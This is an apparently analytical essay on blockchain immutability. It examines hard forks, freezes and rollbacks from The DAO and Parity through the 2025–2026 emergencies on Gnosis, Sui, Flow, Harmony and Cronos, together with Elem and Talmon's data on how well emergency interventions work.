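On 12 December Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, announced that recovering the funds would take a hard fork. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* describes the dispute over the precedent the fork would set. Operators had ten days to install the new software. The fork went live on 22 December, seven weeks after the theft, and moved a reported $9.4 million to a wallet controlled by GnosisDAO, the project's governing body. Coinspeaker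 reported that Gnosis urged operators who had not yet upgraded to do so or face penalties. GnosisDAO later opened a consultation on when it should intervene in future.

The operators used the hard fork to reverse the result after the pool contracts had run, without repairing or pausing any pool. The difference didn't matter to the attacker, who lost the money either way.

### Binding the maker and binding the chain

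A contract binds its maker if the maker has no more power over it than a stranger does. A programmer can ensure this by leaving out the pause function or giving it an expiry date. The contract also binds the people who run the blockchain if they can't or won't set it aside, but no code in the contract can ensure that, because they choose the software that runs it.

Balancer's v5 pools bound Balancer on every blockchain where they ran, but how final their results were depended on the blockchain. Gnosis Chain's operators took back $9.4 million, while across all networks the attackers still held $75.4 million at the time of the November post-mortem. Having sympathetic victims isn't enough to get a fork. The owners of the frozen Parity wallets on Ethereum, who lost access to their ether through a bug, asked for a fork and never got one.

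For the exchange and its reserve, leaving out any off switch makes the first premise true. The second premise, that neither the exchange nor its allies can arrange an override for less than they would gain, is still unsettled. Balancer's experience is only a partial guide, because Gnosis's operators were returning stolen money. An exchange trying to avoid paying its own customers would find an override much harder to justify, but it would be asking people who had already shown they could carry one out.

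### Whether makers need an off switch

A sceptic might say that these contracts don't bind their makers very tightly, because the makers have less direct ways to get what they want. The makers run the website through which most people use the contract, they can publish a replacement, and they can lobby the validators.

Balancer's use of its website in August 2023 shows how well this can work. A researcher had reported a flaw that put about 20 percent of the exchange's $1 billion in deposits at risk. Balancer couldn't pause all the affected pools, so it published a warning and built a page for easy withdrawals. Depositors withdrew most of the money at risk within 48 hours, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*. By Balancer's estimate, 99.7 percent of it was safe two days before the attack. But these depositors wanted to withdraw, and the code allowed it. Compound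 was asking people to give up money, and they kept more than half of the COMP they had wrongly claimed.

Replacement contracts have been less effective. *Payload PR* introduced v6 and arranged to stop the creation of new v5 pools, but existing v5 pools were still handling millions of dollars in trades at the time of the attack about eighteen months later. A maker can block new deposits and move its rewards elsewhere, but it can't force depositors to withdraw. Some owners may have forgotten their deposits. A proposer of the later repayment plan suspected that much of the money in the oldest pools would never be claimed.

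Taking down a website or publishing a replacement contract therefore works only on people who go along with the change. These methods seriously weaken a promise about how a company will treat future customers, since the company can send them to a new contract with worse terms. They matter much less for a promise to pay people who are waiting for their money. If the exchange took down its website and published a new contract, any customer who knew how to reach the old one could still trigger the $50 million payout. Lobbying validators for a fork is the exception, because a fork also applies to people who don't go along with it.

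Makers can also gain influence from a rescue. Balancer and the security firm Certora removed $4.1 million from v5-type pools that attackers had not yet reached. They had no special access to these pools, so they had to remove the money as a friendly hacker would. Outsiders rescued another $3.9 million. The terms proposed for returning this money in Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* required depositors to claim it and to release Balancer from liability for the exploit. After 180 days, governance could decide what to do with any unclaimed money. One user asked why Balancer didn't just send the tokens back to their owners.

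## Ethereum's forks and its refusals to fork

In July 2016 Ethereum's community moved about 12 million ether out of a failed investment fund and its offshoots to return it to the investors, although no rule of the chain allowed this. It hasn't done anything similar since, even after several losses that were larger in dollars. These decisions are the main evidence on the second premise, that nobody can arrange an override for less than they would gain from it.

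### How The DAO worked and failed

The fund was The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". The start-up Slock.it wrote the code. The fund opened on 30 April 2016, and for 28 days anyone could send it ether and receive tokens. It collected about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, from an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people. DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* puts the ether collected at 14 percent of all ether in existence. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund, and the code would pay the winners. The terms on its website stated that the code would prevail over any conflicting description of it.

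An investor who disliked the majority's decisions could leave through a "split", which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The ether then had to stay there for several weeks.

In early June, programmers found a flaw in how contracts like this one made payments. Slock.it prepared an update but could not install it without a two-week review and a token-holder vote. Compound faced a similar constraint five years later. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. Sirer, a computer scientist, had called for a moratorium on The DAO three weeks before the attack.

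Suppose the attacker had 100 ether in the fund.

1. The attacker's token holder is a small contract, which asks The DAO for a split. The DAO looks up its balance and sends 100 ether to the child DAO.
2. Before setting the balance to zero, The DAO also makes a reward payment to the attacker's contract. Receiving a payment allows a contract to run code of its own.
3. The attacker's code uses this moment to ask for the split again. The DAO's records still show 100 ether, so it sends another 100.
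4. The code repeats this many times within one transaction. After thirty rounds, 3,000 ether has left on the strength of a balance of 100.

On 17 June an unknown attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth some $55 million, this way. A group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to drain the rest of the fund before anyone else could.

The waiting period applied to the attacker as well. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users the same day that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. The delay kept the stolen ether in a known place while the community argued over it.

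### The freeze that failed

Developers first proposed a soft fork in which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would stop the thief while everyone discussed what to do next. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), miners would vote through the gas limit of each block, which caps how much computing its transactions may use. Supporters would lower the limit from 4.7 million units to 4 million or less by block 1,800,000, due on 30 June. Miners who didn't update their software would count as opponents.

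On 28 June Hacking Distributed (2016), a computer science blog, described an attack on the planned soft fork. An attacker could send a transaction that does a million rounds of pointless arithmetic and then calls the frozen fund. Normally the sender pays for that work even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, the miner would do the work and then have to discard the transaction, including its fee. An attacker could therefore keep miners busy at almost no cost, and could offer a very high fee to be processed first, since nobody would collect it. Miners couldn't reliably spot such transactions in advance, because in general the only way to find out what a program does is to run it.

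The same day, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the chain's development, advised miners in *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) to vote against the soft fork until somebody found a better solution. It noted that the thief could take nothing before 14 July. The soft fork never took effect.

Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) went further and argued that the same attack would punish any majority of miners who block transactions based on what the transactions do. The attack is an obstacle to some freezes, but a narrower one than the title suggests. A miner can see who signed a transaction before running it, so blocking an ordinary account takes little computation. But the stolen ether was in a contract, which other people's contracts could call indirectly.

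### The coin vote and the hard fork

With two weeks left, the only options were a hard fork or doing nothing. Wilcke set out the plan for the fork on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). Developers had listed The DAO, its child DAOs and their side accounts. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in those accounts to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

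Geth, the Foundation's node software, could run with or without the fork, and a vote of ether holders, with one vote per ether, decided the default setting. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) gives the result as 87.28 percent in favour, though it wrongly describes the voters as The DAO's token holders. Buterin later put turnout at only 4.5 percent of all ether, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*, and other estimates are 5 and 6 percent. The owners of about 4 or 5 percent of all ether therefore voted for the fork.

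*Genesis*, a history from Ethereum Classic, the chain that rejected the fork, adds that the vote was over within 12 hours of its announcement, while half the world was asleep, and that one address cast a quarter of the votes. Removing that address wouldn't have changed the result, because even if it voted in favour, 83 percent of the remaining votes were also in favour. The low turnout is a more serious problem, since nobody knows what the other 95 percent wanted.

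Miners then had to choose which chain to mine. One mining pool joined the fork even though its members had voted 65 percent against it. Its operators explained that all the other major pools were joining and that they wouldn't risk their members' income on a chain likely to lose. According to Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain on 20 July, but some of them may have joined for the same reason rather than because they supported the fork.

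### Why it was not a rollback

The fork didn't erase any blocks. Someone who bought a bicycle with ether on 18 June had still paid for it on 21 July. The theft also stayed in the ledger, followed a month later by an entry that took the ether from the thief. The official specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, describes a transfer from a list of accounts to a recovery contract. Buterin called this an "irregular state change", irregular because nobody with the right to move the ether had authorised the transfer under the old rules. People still often describe the fork as a rollback. Fortune (2016) called it "a full rollback of the malicious DAO transactions", and DuPont writes of rolling back the ledger.

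A one-off change of balances is similar to a bank moving money out of a fraudster's account. The difference from a rollback mattered a great deal in practice, because such a change does almost no harm to bystanders. It works only if the money is still where the thief put it.

Ethereum Classic agrees that this was not a rollback but considers it worse, because people intervened in a single contract to replace its result with one they preferred.

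The fork also left money without an obvious owner. Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016) warned the day before that the plan didn't settle what would happen to lost or unallocated coins. In January 2026, about 75,000 ether remained unclaimed, worth more than $220 million according to DL News. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* announced that this ether would pay for work on Ethereum's security, under seven curators, including Buterin.

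### The case for the fork

The fork's supporters regarded the affair as a theft. Colony, a company building on Ethereum, rejected the word "bailout" on its blog. It argued that bank bailouts had rescued reckless institutions at the taxpayer's expense, whereas The DAO's investors were victims of a crime still in progress. It added that since the community could stop the thief, deciding not to fork would also be an exercise of control. A related argument published by Vice was that a judge can disregard the wording of a law when following it would defeat the law's purpose, but code has no judge, so the people who run it have a duty to step in.

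Supporters also feared that Ethereum, then eleven months old, would not survive. Shin (2022), in *Will ETH Survive?*, reports that one insider, Dino Mark, predicted on the first day that ether would fall to 50 cents if the thief could sell. Another Colony essay, whose author disclosed owning DAO tokens, warned that regulators would investigate and that Ethereum's projects would lose $150 million in promised investment. Ethereum also planned to replace mining with staking, which would give a thief with millions of ether a large say in running the chain. Bitcoin Magazine quoted a critic who replied that if one large holder could endanger the planned system, the system itself was at fault.

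The Colony author also thought that talk of immutability was naive. Miners leave old entries alone because tampering would make their own earnings worthless, and they will change those entries when doing so pays better. This is close to the condition for the exchange's $50 million contract, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to rely on a contract.

Many of the people pressing for the fork would get money back from it or had lent their names to The DAO. According to Ethereum Classic, The DAO's curators, who could veto some of its actions, had all worked for the Ethereum project or its foundation. Still, most of the money belonged to thousands of investors who had no part in the decision, so the fork was a restitution override decided by people with a conflict of interest.

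### Ethereum Classic's case for neutrality

Ethereum's website had promised unstoppable applications. The minority who kept the old chain going took this to mean that every contract should be treated alike, including a badly written one. The DAO's investors had accepted terms under which the code was final, and opponents of the fork saw no reason for everyone else to bear the risks of rescuing them. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence objects that the fork made some ether worth less than other ether, depending on what the majority thought of its owner. It accepts forks that fix or upgrade the technology, but never forks that reverse a transaction.

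Opponents also worried that others would ask for rollbacks later. Shin quotes Philip Potter, an executive at the exchange Bitfinex, who warned that governments would notice if they could pressure a supposedly leaderless network into a rollback. Whether governments have tried is a separate question involving the courts, but the simpler prediction that Ethereum would start rescuing every large victim has been wrong so far.

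Ethereum Classic also claims that the fork was unnecessary. The friendly hackers already held 70 percent of the money. They could have followed the thief into every new child DAO and split again each time, so that neither side could ever withdraw the rest. Investors would have lost at most 30 percent. Hacking Distributed, however, estimated that investors could lose between 30 and 100 percent without a fork.

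The old chain offered a partial test, because the same standoff continued there after the fork. The friendly hackers stopped defending, and the thief ended up with about 3.5 million of Ethereum Classic's coins. The Ethereum Classic project blames the hackers for giving up, which is fair, since they had little reason to continue once the fork had repaid investors on the other chain. But the outcome also shows how much the plan depended on a few volunteers, who would have had to keep going as long as the thief did.

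### Who decided that the rules didn't apply

Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, interpret the episode through an old dispute in legal philosophy. Hans Kelsen held that a rule is valid if people made it by the correct procedure, whatever its content, and that this keeps anyone from ruling by personal will. A blockchain resembles Kelsen's legal order, because nodes check whether a transaction follows the protocol and never ask whether it is fair. Carl Schmitt replied that rules work only in normal times. In an emergency, somebody has to decide that the rules are suspended, and that person is the real sovereign. (Reijers and colleagues distance themselves from Schmitt, who embraced Nazism, but think his criticism needs an answer.)

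Reijers and colleagues describe The DAO affair as a "state of exception". The existing rules contained no way to return the money, and no procedure specified who could declare an emergency or for how long. Core developers and members of the Foundation first discussed the options in private, then decided that there was an emergency, wrote the software, chose how to poll the community and set the deadline. Reijers and colleagues conclude that this group was already Ethereum's sovereign before the fork, and that the miners and users who installed the update were approving a decision others had made for them.

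This fits the coin vote and the reluctant mining pool well. It fits the soft fork less well, since the same developers had to abandon that plan within days when outsiders found a flaw. They also could not stop the old chain from surviving. A group that can write the only proposal has a lot of power, but it still needs a proposal that works and enough people willing to run it. If the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, refusing to make one shows who is sovereign as much as making one does.

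### Parity and Bybit

Parity Technologies wrote one of the two main programs for running an Ethereum node, as well as wallets that required several people's signatures. To save space, many of these wallets relied on a single shared contract for most of their code. Parity had left that contract without an owner. On 6 November 2017 a user made himself its owner, apparently by accident, and then triggered its self-destruct function. The wallets now pointed to code that no longer existed, which froze 513,774 ether in 587 of them. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* values the loss at $180 million. More than half of it belonged to Polkadot, a new blockchain project led by Gavin Wood, one of Ethereum's co-founders.

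The repair would have been simple. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked at Parity, proposed a hard fork (EIP-999) that would put a corrected copy of the shared contract back at its old address without changing anyone else's balance. In a week-long vote weighted by ether holdings, about 55 percent was against the proposal and 39 percent in favour. Parity said it did not intend to split the chain, and developers never scheduled the fork.

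In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. They had altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff signed away control of a wallet while believing they were approving a routine transfer. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, said he would support a rollback, arguing that Ethereum had already given up immutability in 2016. Blockworks dismissed the debate as trolling.

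Repeating the 2016 method was hardly possible, because a fork takes days to prepare. The thieves began spreading the ether over many addresses within hours and soon swapped much of it for bitcoin. A true rollback would have recovered the ether, but it would also have reversed everyone else's transactions since the theft. If a customer had sold ether for dollars in that time and withdrawn the dollars, a rollback would have returned her ether while she kept the dollars, leaving the buyer with nothing.

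| | The DAO (2016) | Parity (2017) | Bybit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ether | About 14%; the thief took less than a third of that | About 0.5% | About 0.4% |
| Who lost | Thousands of investors, many Ethereum insiders among them | Start-ups and other wallet owners, including a project led by a co-founder | One exchange, which covered its customers' losses |
| Could a fork still catch the funds? | Yes, for about four weeks | Yes, indefinitely | Only in the first hours |
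| Damage to others | Almost no balances affected, but the chain split | No balances affected, but a risk of another split | A rollback would undo everyone's later transactions |
| Outcome | Fork | No fork | No fork |

The refusal to fork for Parity is the more informative of the two, because neither technical difficulty nor a lack of influence explains why the victims failed to get a fork. The money would have been easy to recover, and the victims had powerful allies and their own node software through which they could distribute a fork.

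Several other explanations remain possible. As a share of all ether, the Parity loss was about a thirtieth the size of The DAO's. The network was older, and more businesses depended on its reputation for leaving contracts alone. People had also seen the 2016 fork split the chain, and may have wanted to avoid another split whatever they thought of the victims. The Parity case had no thief to punish. It also had no deadline, so the community lost nothing by waiting, while waiting in 2016 would have let the attacker escape. All of these factors differed between the two cases, so comparing them doesn't let us identify which one mattered. The Bybit case doesn't help much, because nobody had a workable fork to refuse.

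For the exchange with $50 million at stake, it may not matter which explanation is right. Its contract would hold a tiny share of all ether, and it would have a much worse case for a fork than The DAO's investors or Parity's wallet owners had. Parity's failure suggests that the community would refuse. Someone relying on a contract that held 14 percent of all ether should be less confident. If the community refused Parity on principle, that contract is safe too, but if it refused because the sum was small, it might fork to override the contract, as it did with The DAO. No later loss has come close to that share, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

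### The difficulty bomb

Ethereum's developers also tried to bind themselves, and here there was no theft to complicate matters. Miners had reason to resist the planned move to staking, since it would leave them with expensive machines and nothing to mine. In September 2015 the developers therefore added the "difficulty bomb", code that would gradually make mining impractical. It added an extra amount to the difficulty of the mining puzzle at every block:

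**extra difficulty = 2^(*k* − 2)**, where *k* is the block number divided by 100,000, rounded down

The amount added to each block's difficulty doubled every 100,000 blocks, or a little over two weeks at the normal speed. At block 1,000,000 it was 2^8, or 256, too small to notice when the difficulty was in the trillions. By block 4,200,000, in the summer of 2017, it was 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. The time between blocks rose from about 15 seconds to about 30, and would have kept growing until the chain was close to useless.

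Staking wasn't ready, so in October 2017 a hard fork subtracted 3 million from the block number in the formula, which made the extra difficulty negligible again. Further forks postponed the bomb in February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. When Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022, the formula was using a block number 11.4 million below the real one.

The difficulty bomb was meant to commit Ethereum to switching to proof of stake by a certain date, but developers postponed it six times. This was easy because no one stood to lose from the delay. Users wanted a working chain, miners wanted to keep mining, and developers needed more time. Similarly, a lock on Maria's money does little if she and her partner both want the money released early and they also run the computers that enforce the lock. The exchange's contract is different because its customers would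 fight any change.

The bomb still had some effect, because it ruled out doing nothing. The developers had to return to the question each time the bomb began to slow the chain, and everyone had to install new software to keep the chain running. Miners who wanted to stay with the old system also had to organise a fork of their own. Some did so in 2022 and removed the bomb from their version. Ethereum Classic, which had no plan to give up mining, had removed it in 2018. Its principles allowed this as a technical change, although the bomb was as much a part of the original code as The DAO was.

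### Leaving as a limit on override

Node operators who reject a hard fork can stay on the old chain, which limits what a majority can change. If the majority breaks rules that many users value, those users can move to another chain and take some of the currency's value with them.

Leaving the forked chain was unusually easy in 2016. Buterin (2016) confirmed in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who held ether before the fork now had the same number of coins on both chains, so holders didn't have to choose a side. The exchange Poloniex listed the old chain's coin within days. The coin's price rose from about 1 percent of ether's to a peak of 40 percent a week later.

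The threat faded, and Sirer notes that Ethereum Classic is now worth far less than 1 percent of Ethereum, so an opponent of the fork who held 100 ether and stayed only with the old chain would today have coins worth less than one ether. The new chain kept the name, most of the developers and the Foundation's money. The old chain had fewer miners to protect it, which left it open to the majority attacks of 2019 and 2020. Early users of both chains also faced replay attacks. A payment signed for one chain was valid on the other too, so a stranger could copy it there and spend coins the owner had meant to keep.

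Leaving would probably be harder today. When a chain splits, its own currency exists on both sides, but many tokens on Ethereum now represent something outside it, such as dollars in a company's bank account. The company can't pay out the same dollar twice, so it has to recognise one chain, and the tokens on the other become worthless. Reijers and colleagues argue that if a fork would wipe out the wealth of everybody who opposes it, going along with it is hardly voluntary.

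The two sides were more hostile in a dispute on Steem, a blockchain for blogging. Steem's coin holders elect 20 main block producers, called witnesses, with votes in proportion to their coins. Steemit, the company behind the site, held about a fifth of all coins, which it had mined in the early days. It had promised to use them for development, not voting, but no code enforced the promise. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company. The witnesses feared that Sun would use the coins to take over, so they adopted a soft fork that froze the coins.

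Sun turned to three large exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. On 2 March they used their customers' deposits to vote in new witnesses, who lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes, but by then Sun's side had enough votes of its own to block the opposition. On 20 March much of the old community left for a new chain, Hive, which copied the ledger so that people kept their balances but left out Steemit's coins. Hive's founders were escaping an override, but this exclusion was also an override, and it was partly self-serving because it removed the largest block of votes rivalling their own.

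Steem's new leadership retaliated in May with a hard fork that took 23.6 million coins, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to people who had supported Hive. Sun had no votes on Hive, but he still had votes on Steem, where these users had left coins.

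## Emergency freezes, halts and rollbacks

Ethereum's community took almost five weeks to return The DAO's money. On many younger blockchains, a company or foundation works closely with a few dozen validators, and together they can stop the chain within hours. These chains provide the best evidence of how easily people can override the code when only a few have to agree, and for whom they do it.

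### Repairing a fault or reversing a transaction

Even Bitcoin has discarded blocks. On 15 August 2010 someone created about 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction, although the rules allow only 21 million to exist. The sum of the transaction's outputs was too large for the software to store, so it wrapped round to a number low enough to pass the check. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, released corrected software within about five hours. Miners who installed it built a new chain from the last good block, and by the next day it was longer than the original chain. More than 50 blocks dropped out of the ledger, although miners could include the honest payments from those blocks again.

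That repair restored a rule that every user already believed was in force. Stellar, another blockchain, made a less drastic repair in 2025. A bug had corrupted 478 data entries and gone unnoticed for 35 days, according to the Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem*. Validators voted for an upgrade that corrected the damaged entries without changing the transaction history.

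The DAO fork was different because it changed a result that Ethereum's nodes had computed correctly. Anyone relying on a contract should worry more about this kind of override, but the distinction between the two kinds can be abused. For example, an exchange that regrets promising its customers a $50 million payout has an incentive to call the promise a bug.

### Five emergencies

| Chain | What the attacker did | Who decided | Timing | Outcome |
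|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | Forged coins worth about $570 million | Core team and validators | Halt within hours, restart the next day | About $100–110 million escaped |
| Sui, May 2025 | Took about $220 million from an exchange | Validators and foundation, then a vote by stake | Freeze the same day, vote a week later | $162 million recovered |
| Flow, December 2025 | Forged tokens and got away with about $3.9 million | Flow's team, validators and a council | Rollback plan dropped within days | 1,060 accounts restricted, no rollback |
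| Harmony, August 2026 | Forged 3.01 trillion coins | Harmony's team and validators | Repair in five hours, rollback after five days | More than 141,000 blocks erased |
| Cronos, August 2026 | Borrowed $120.4 million against a nearly worthless token | Validators | Halt within two hours | $111.2 million recovered, 10,961 blocks erased |

The BNB Chain attacker exploited a bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. A bridge should release coins on one chain only after checking a proof that someone has given them up on the other. The attacker forged such proofs and created 2 million BNB, the chain's currency. The chain had just 26 active validators at the time. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) describes how the core team worked with them to pause the whole chain, which stopped everyone's payments, and then issued software that blocked the attacker's address.

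Sui's validators froze stolen money without stopping the chain. After a thief robbed Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, the validators added the thief's two addresses to a list in their software's settings and restarted their nodes, which then rejected any transaction from those addresses. As on Gnosis Chain, returning the money took a further step. Cetus asked for a vote on an upgrade that would move the frozen $162 million without the thief's signature. Validators holding 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the Sui Foundation abstained. The coins went to a wallet that required signatures from four of six keys, held by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm.

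That large majority approved only the transfer. The validators and the foundation had already frozen the money without asking anybody. Bybit found that Sui had been able to freeze money this way since April 2023, and that the public learned of it only when Sui used the power two years later.

### Why Flow retreated and Harmony did not

In December 2025 an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators halted the network, and Flow's team proposed rolling the ledger back to a point before the attack. Companies that run bridges to Flow objected. *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* quotes Alex Smirnov, co-founder of one of those companies, deBridge, complaining of "zero communication or coordination".

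Smirnov worried about customers who had used a bridge during the period Flow wanted to erase. Suppose one of them moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum an hour after the attack. A rollback would restore her $10,000 on Flow, but Ethereum's ledger would still show the $10,000 she had received there. Someone who had moved money from Ethereum to Flow would lose it on both chains. The bridge companies would have had to sort out these claims and perhaps pay some of them.

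Flow also had little to gain from a rollback, which could not bring back money that had already left the chain. It had a workable alternative because it could trace the counterfeit tokens. According to Elem and Talmon, Flow restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000, and a council then destroyed the counterfeits. This still required an override, because validators had to approve an upgrade that gave an official account powers it doesn't normally have. Flow promised to revoke those powers afterwards.

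Harmony's problem was much larger relative to the size of the chain. Harmony splits its ledger into parallel chains called shards, and moving coins between them produces a receipt that the receiving shard should accept only once. On 12 August 2026 an attacker got a shard to accept the same receipts repeatedly. The forged coins came to about 200 times the legitimate supply of ONE, Harmony's currency. According to the security firm Verichains, the first public alert came at 01:42 UTC, a repaired version of the software followed by 06:30, and a rollback on 17–18 August discarded 109,126 legitimate user transactions.

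Harmony considered destroying the forged coins, blocking the attacker's wallets, replaying only the honest transactions and moving everyone to a new token, but objected that the forged coins had already passed through trading pools and bridges. Destroying them could punish users who had bought them in good faith, while leaving them would keep the currency diluted. The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026) quotes Harmony as calling a single cut-off for everybody the "fairest and most secure" choice.

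Flow could separate the bad tokens from the good ones and Harmony said it could not, which explains most of the difference. But both accounts rely heavily on what the projects said about themselves, and bargaining power may have mattered too. The bridge companies stood to lose money from Flow's rollback and had the means to resist it. Harmony also had critics, who warned that repeated interventions erode trust and set a precedent for abuse (Crowdfund Insider, *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*, 2026), but they did not stop the rollback.

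The rollback left exchanges to decide who bore the loss on any forged ONE already sold there. Less than three weeks later, Harmony announced that it would wind down and move its token to Ethereum, explaining that "threats posed by state actors and AI agents are too great" (Harrison 2026, *Harmony shuts down over AI fears*).

Cronos went further than Harmony by rewinding a chain whose own software had no fault to repair. On 30 August 2026 an attacker pushed up the price of TONIC, a rarely traded token, about a hundredfold in minutes. The attacker then used it as collateral to borrow from Tectonic, the chain's largest lending service, whose contracts accepted the inflated price. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, reports that validators erased the chain's previous hour and 54 minutes of activity. They couldn't reach $9.19 million that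 had already moved elsewhere.

White points out in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos has relatively few validators and that the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist rollbacks only because thousands of independent operators around the world would have to cooperate. This is Schelling's remedy of involving too many people to negotiate with, which Cronos lacked.

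### How often overrides happen and how well they work

Famous cases may give a distorted picture, so Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 104 that no emergency power could have stopped, including the collapse of the exchange FTX and scams by projects' own founders. In 130 of the remaining 601, or about one in five, somebody used an emergency power. Those 130 cases involved $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion in losses, so interventions are much more common when a lot of money is at stake, and a large contract may not get the same treatment as a small one.

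Emergency interventions fail more often than they succeed. Elem's forum post *Legitimate Overrides* estimates that people tried to intervene for 80.6 percent of the money at risk and saved 26.5 percent. After the Balancer theft in 2025, the blockchain Sonic froze suspected addresses within two hours, but the attacker had signed approvals that let a different address move the tokens, and 78.5 percent of the money was lost.

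For 52 cases, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and the outcome.

| Who could trigger the override | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with a mandate | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

These scores don't show that voting works best. Key holders usually act while a thief is still taking money, and their score depends on how much they save. In the Sui and Gnosis cases, validators had frozen the money before the decision that counts as governance, so the score largely measures whether the community could hand over frozen money. Another of the five was a vote on emergency settings at the lending service MakerDAO when a dollar-backed token lost its peg, which involved no theft.

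Five cases are also very few. An earlier version of the figures, which still appears in part of the paper, had six governance cases and an average of 73.2 percent. The average rose by more than 14 points after Elem and Talmon reclassified two cases. They acknowledge that the governance figure isn't a clean measure of containment. The ordering by speed is more believable, since holding a vote takes longer than acting without one.

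They also compared narrow interventions, which affect particular accounts or functions, with broad ones that stop a whole service or chain. The average share of money saved was similar, at 43.5 percent for narrow interventions and 40.4 percent for broad ones, but the median was 25.8 percent for narrow interventions and only 10 percent for broad ones. In this sample, stopping a whole service or chain didn't protect money better than a narrow intervention.

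### Putting a price on an emergency power

Elem and Talmon propose a formula for choosing who should hold an emergency power:

**expected cost = standing cost + chance of an attack × (time to contain it × loss per hour + disruption)**

If there are several kinds of attack, the second part is a sum over them. The standing cost is the harm to the project from users' distrust of the power, whether or not anyone uses it. Disruption is the one-off harm to honest users when someone uses the power.

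A hypothetical lending service holds $100 million and faces a 20 percent chance of an attack this year. Using the emergency power causes $1 million of disruption. The standing costs in this table and the two speeds at which the thief works are invented.

| Who holds the power | Standing cost | Time | Expected cost if the thief takes $1 million an hour | Expected cost if the thief takes $20 million an hour |
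|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | $3 million | 30 minutes | 3 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 1) = $3.3 million | 3 + 0.2 × (10 + 1) = $5.2 million |
| Council | $1 million | 90 minutes | 1 + 0.2 × (1.5 + 1) = $1.5 million | 1 + 0.2 × (30 + 1) = $7.2 million |
| Token vote | $0.1 million | 72 hours | 0.1 + 0.2 × (72 + 1) = $14.7 million | 0.1 + 0.2 × (100 + 1) = $20.3 million |

The council is the best choice against a slow thief, and the key holders are best against a fast one. The loss in the bottom right cell is capped at $100 million because that is all the service holds, though the formula doesn't include this cap. With no emergency power, the expected cost would be 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million. Against the fast thief, the vote is slightly worse than no emergency power because it comes after the money is gone.

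The result depends heavily on the standing cost, which is the hardest number to find. Elem and Talmon calculate it as the project's market value, multiplied by a discount for the type of power, multiplied by one minus a score for community sentiment. If the lending service's token is worth $100 million, the discount is 3 percent and sentiment is neutral, the cost is $3 million. They measured sentiment by running 271 posts through a program that scores words as positive or negative. The average was 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they read as a tendency to accept interventions, though it is barely above neutral. The score for the Gnosis fork is based on only three posts.

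Elem and Talmon say that designers should treat these quantities as aids to thinking, which seems right. The formula shows that a slow power can be worthless and that even an unused one has a standing cost, but it can't measure that cost. It also counts only attacks by outsiders, so the standing cost has to include the risk that key holders misuse the power.

### How many chains can freeze money

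The security team at the exchange Bybit examined the code of 166 prominent blockchains. An AI agent picked out candidates, which researchers then checked by hand. They found 16 chains that could already freeze particular addresses and another 19 that could add the ability with fairly small changes.

- **Five chains publish the list of blocked addresses in their code.** VeChain was the first, in December 2019, when it blocked 469 addresses after a theft of about $6.6 million.
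- **Ten keep the list in validators' private settings,** as Sui does, where users can't see it.
- **One, HECO, stores it in a smart contract.** An administrator can add an address with immediate effect.

VeChain objected to being listed among the chains with "hidden" powers because its community had voted for the blocklist. The vote is relevant to who can use the power, but it matters less to someone whose address is on the list.

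The scan probably understates what validators can do, because it looked only for code that blocks addresses, not for people who could agree to change the code. Cronos is on neither list, yet its validators erased two hours of history. Harmony is on the list of 16, but it judged blocking addresses inadequate and rolled back the chain.

Freezing powers also tend to outlast emergencies and spread to other blockchains. BNB Chain added a blocklist during its 2022 emergency and kept it afterwards. Aptos, a blockchain that uses the same programming language as Sui, added a similar function six weeks after the Cetus theft.

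### Should emergency powers be part of the rules?

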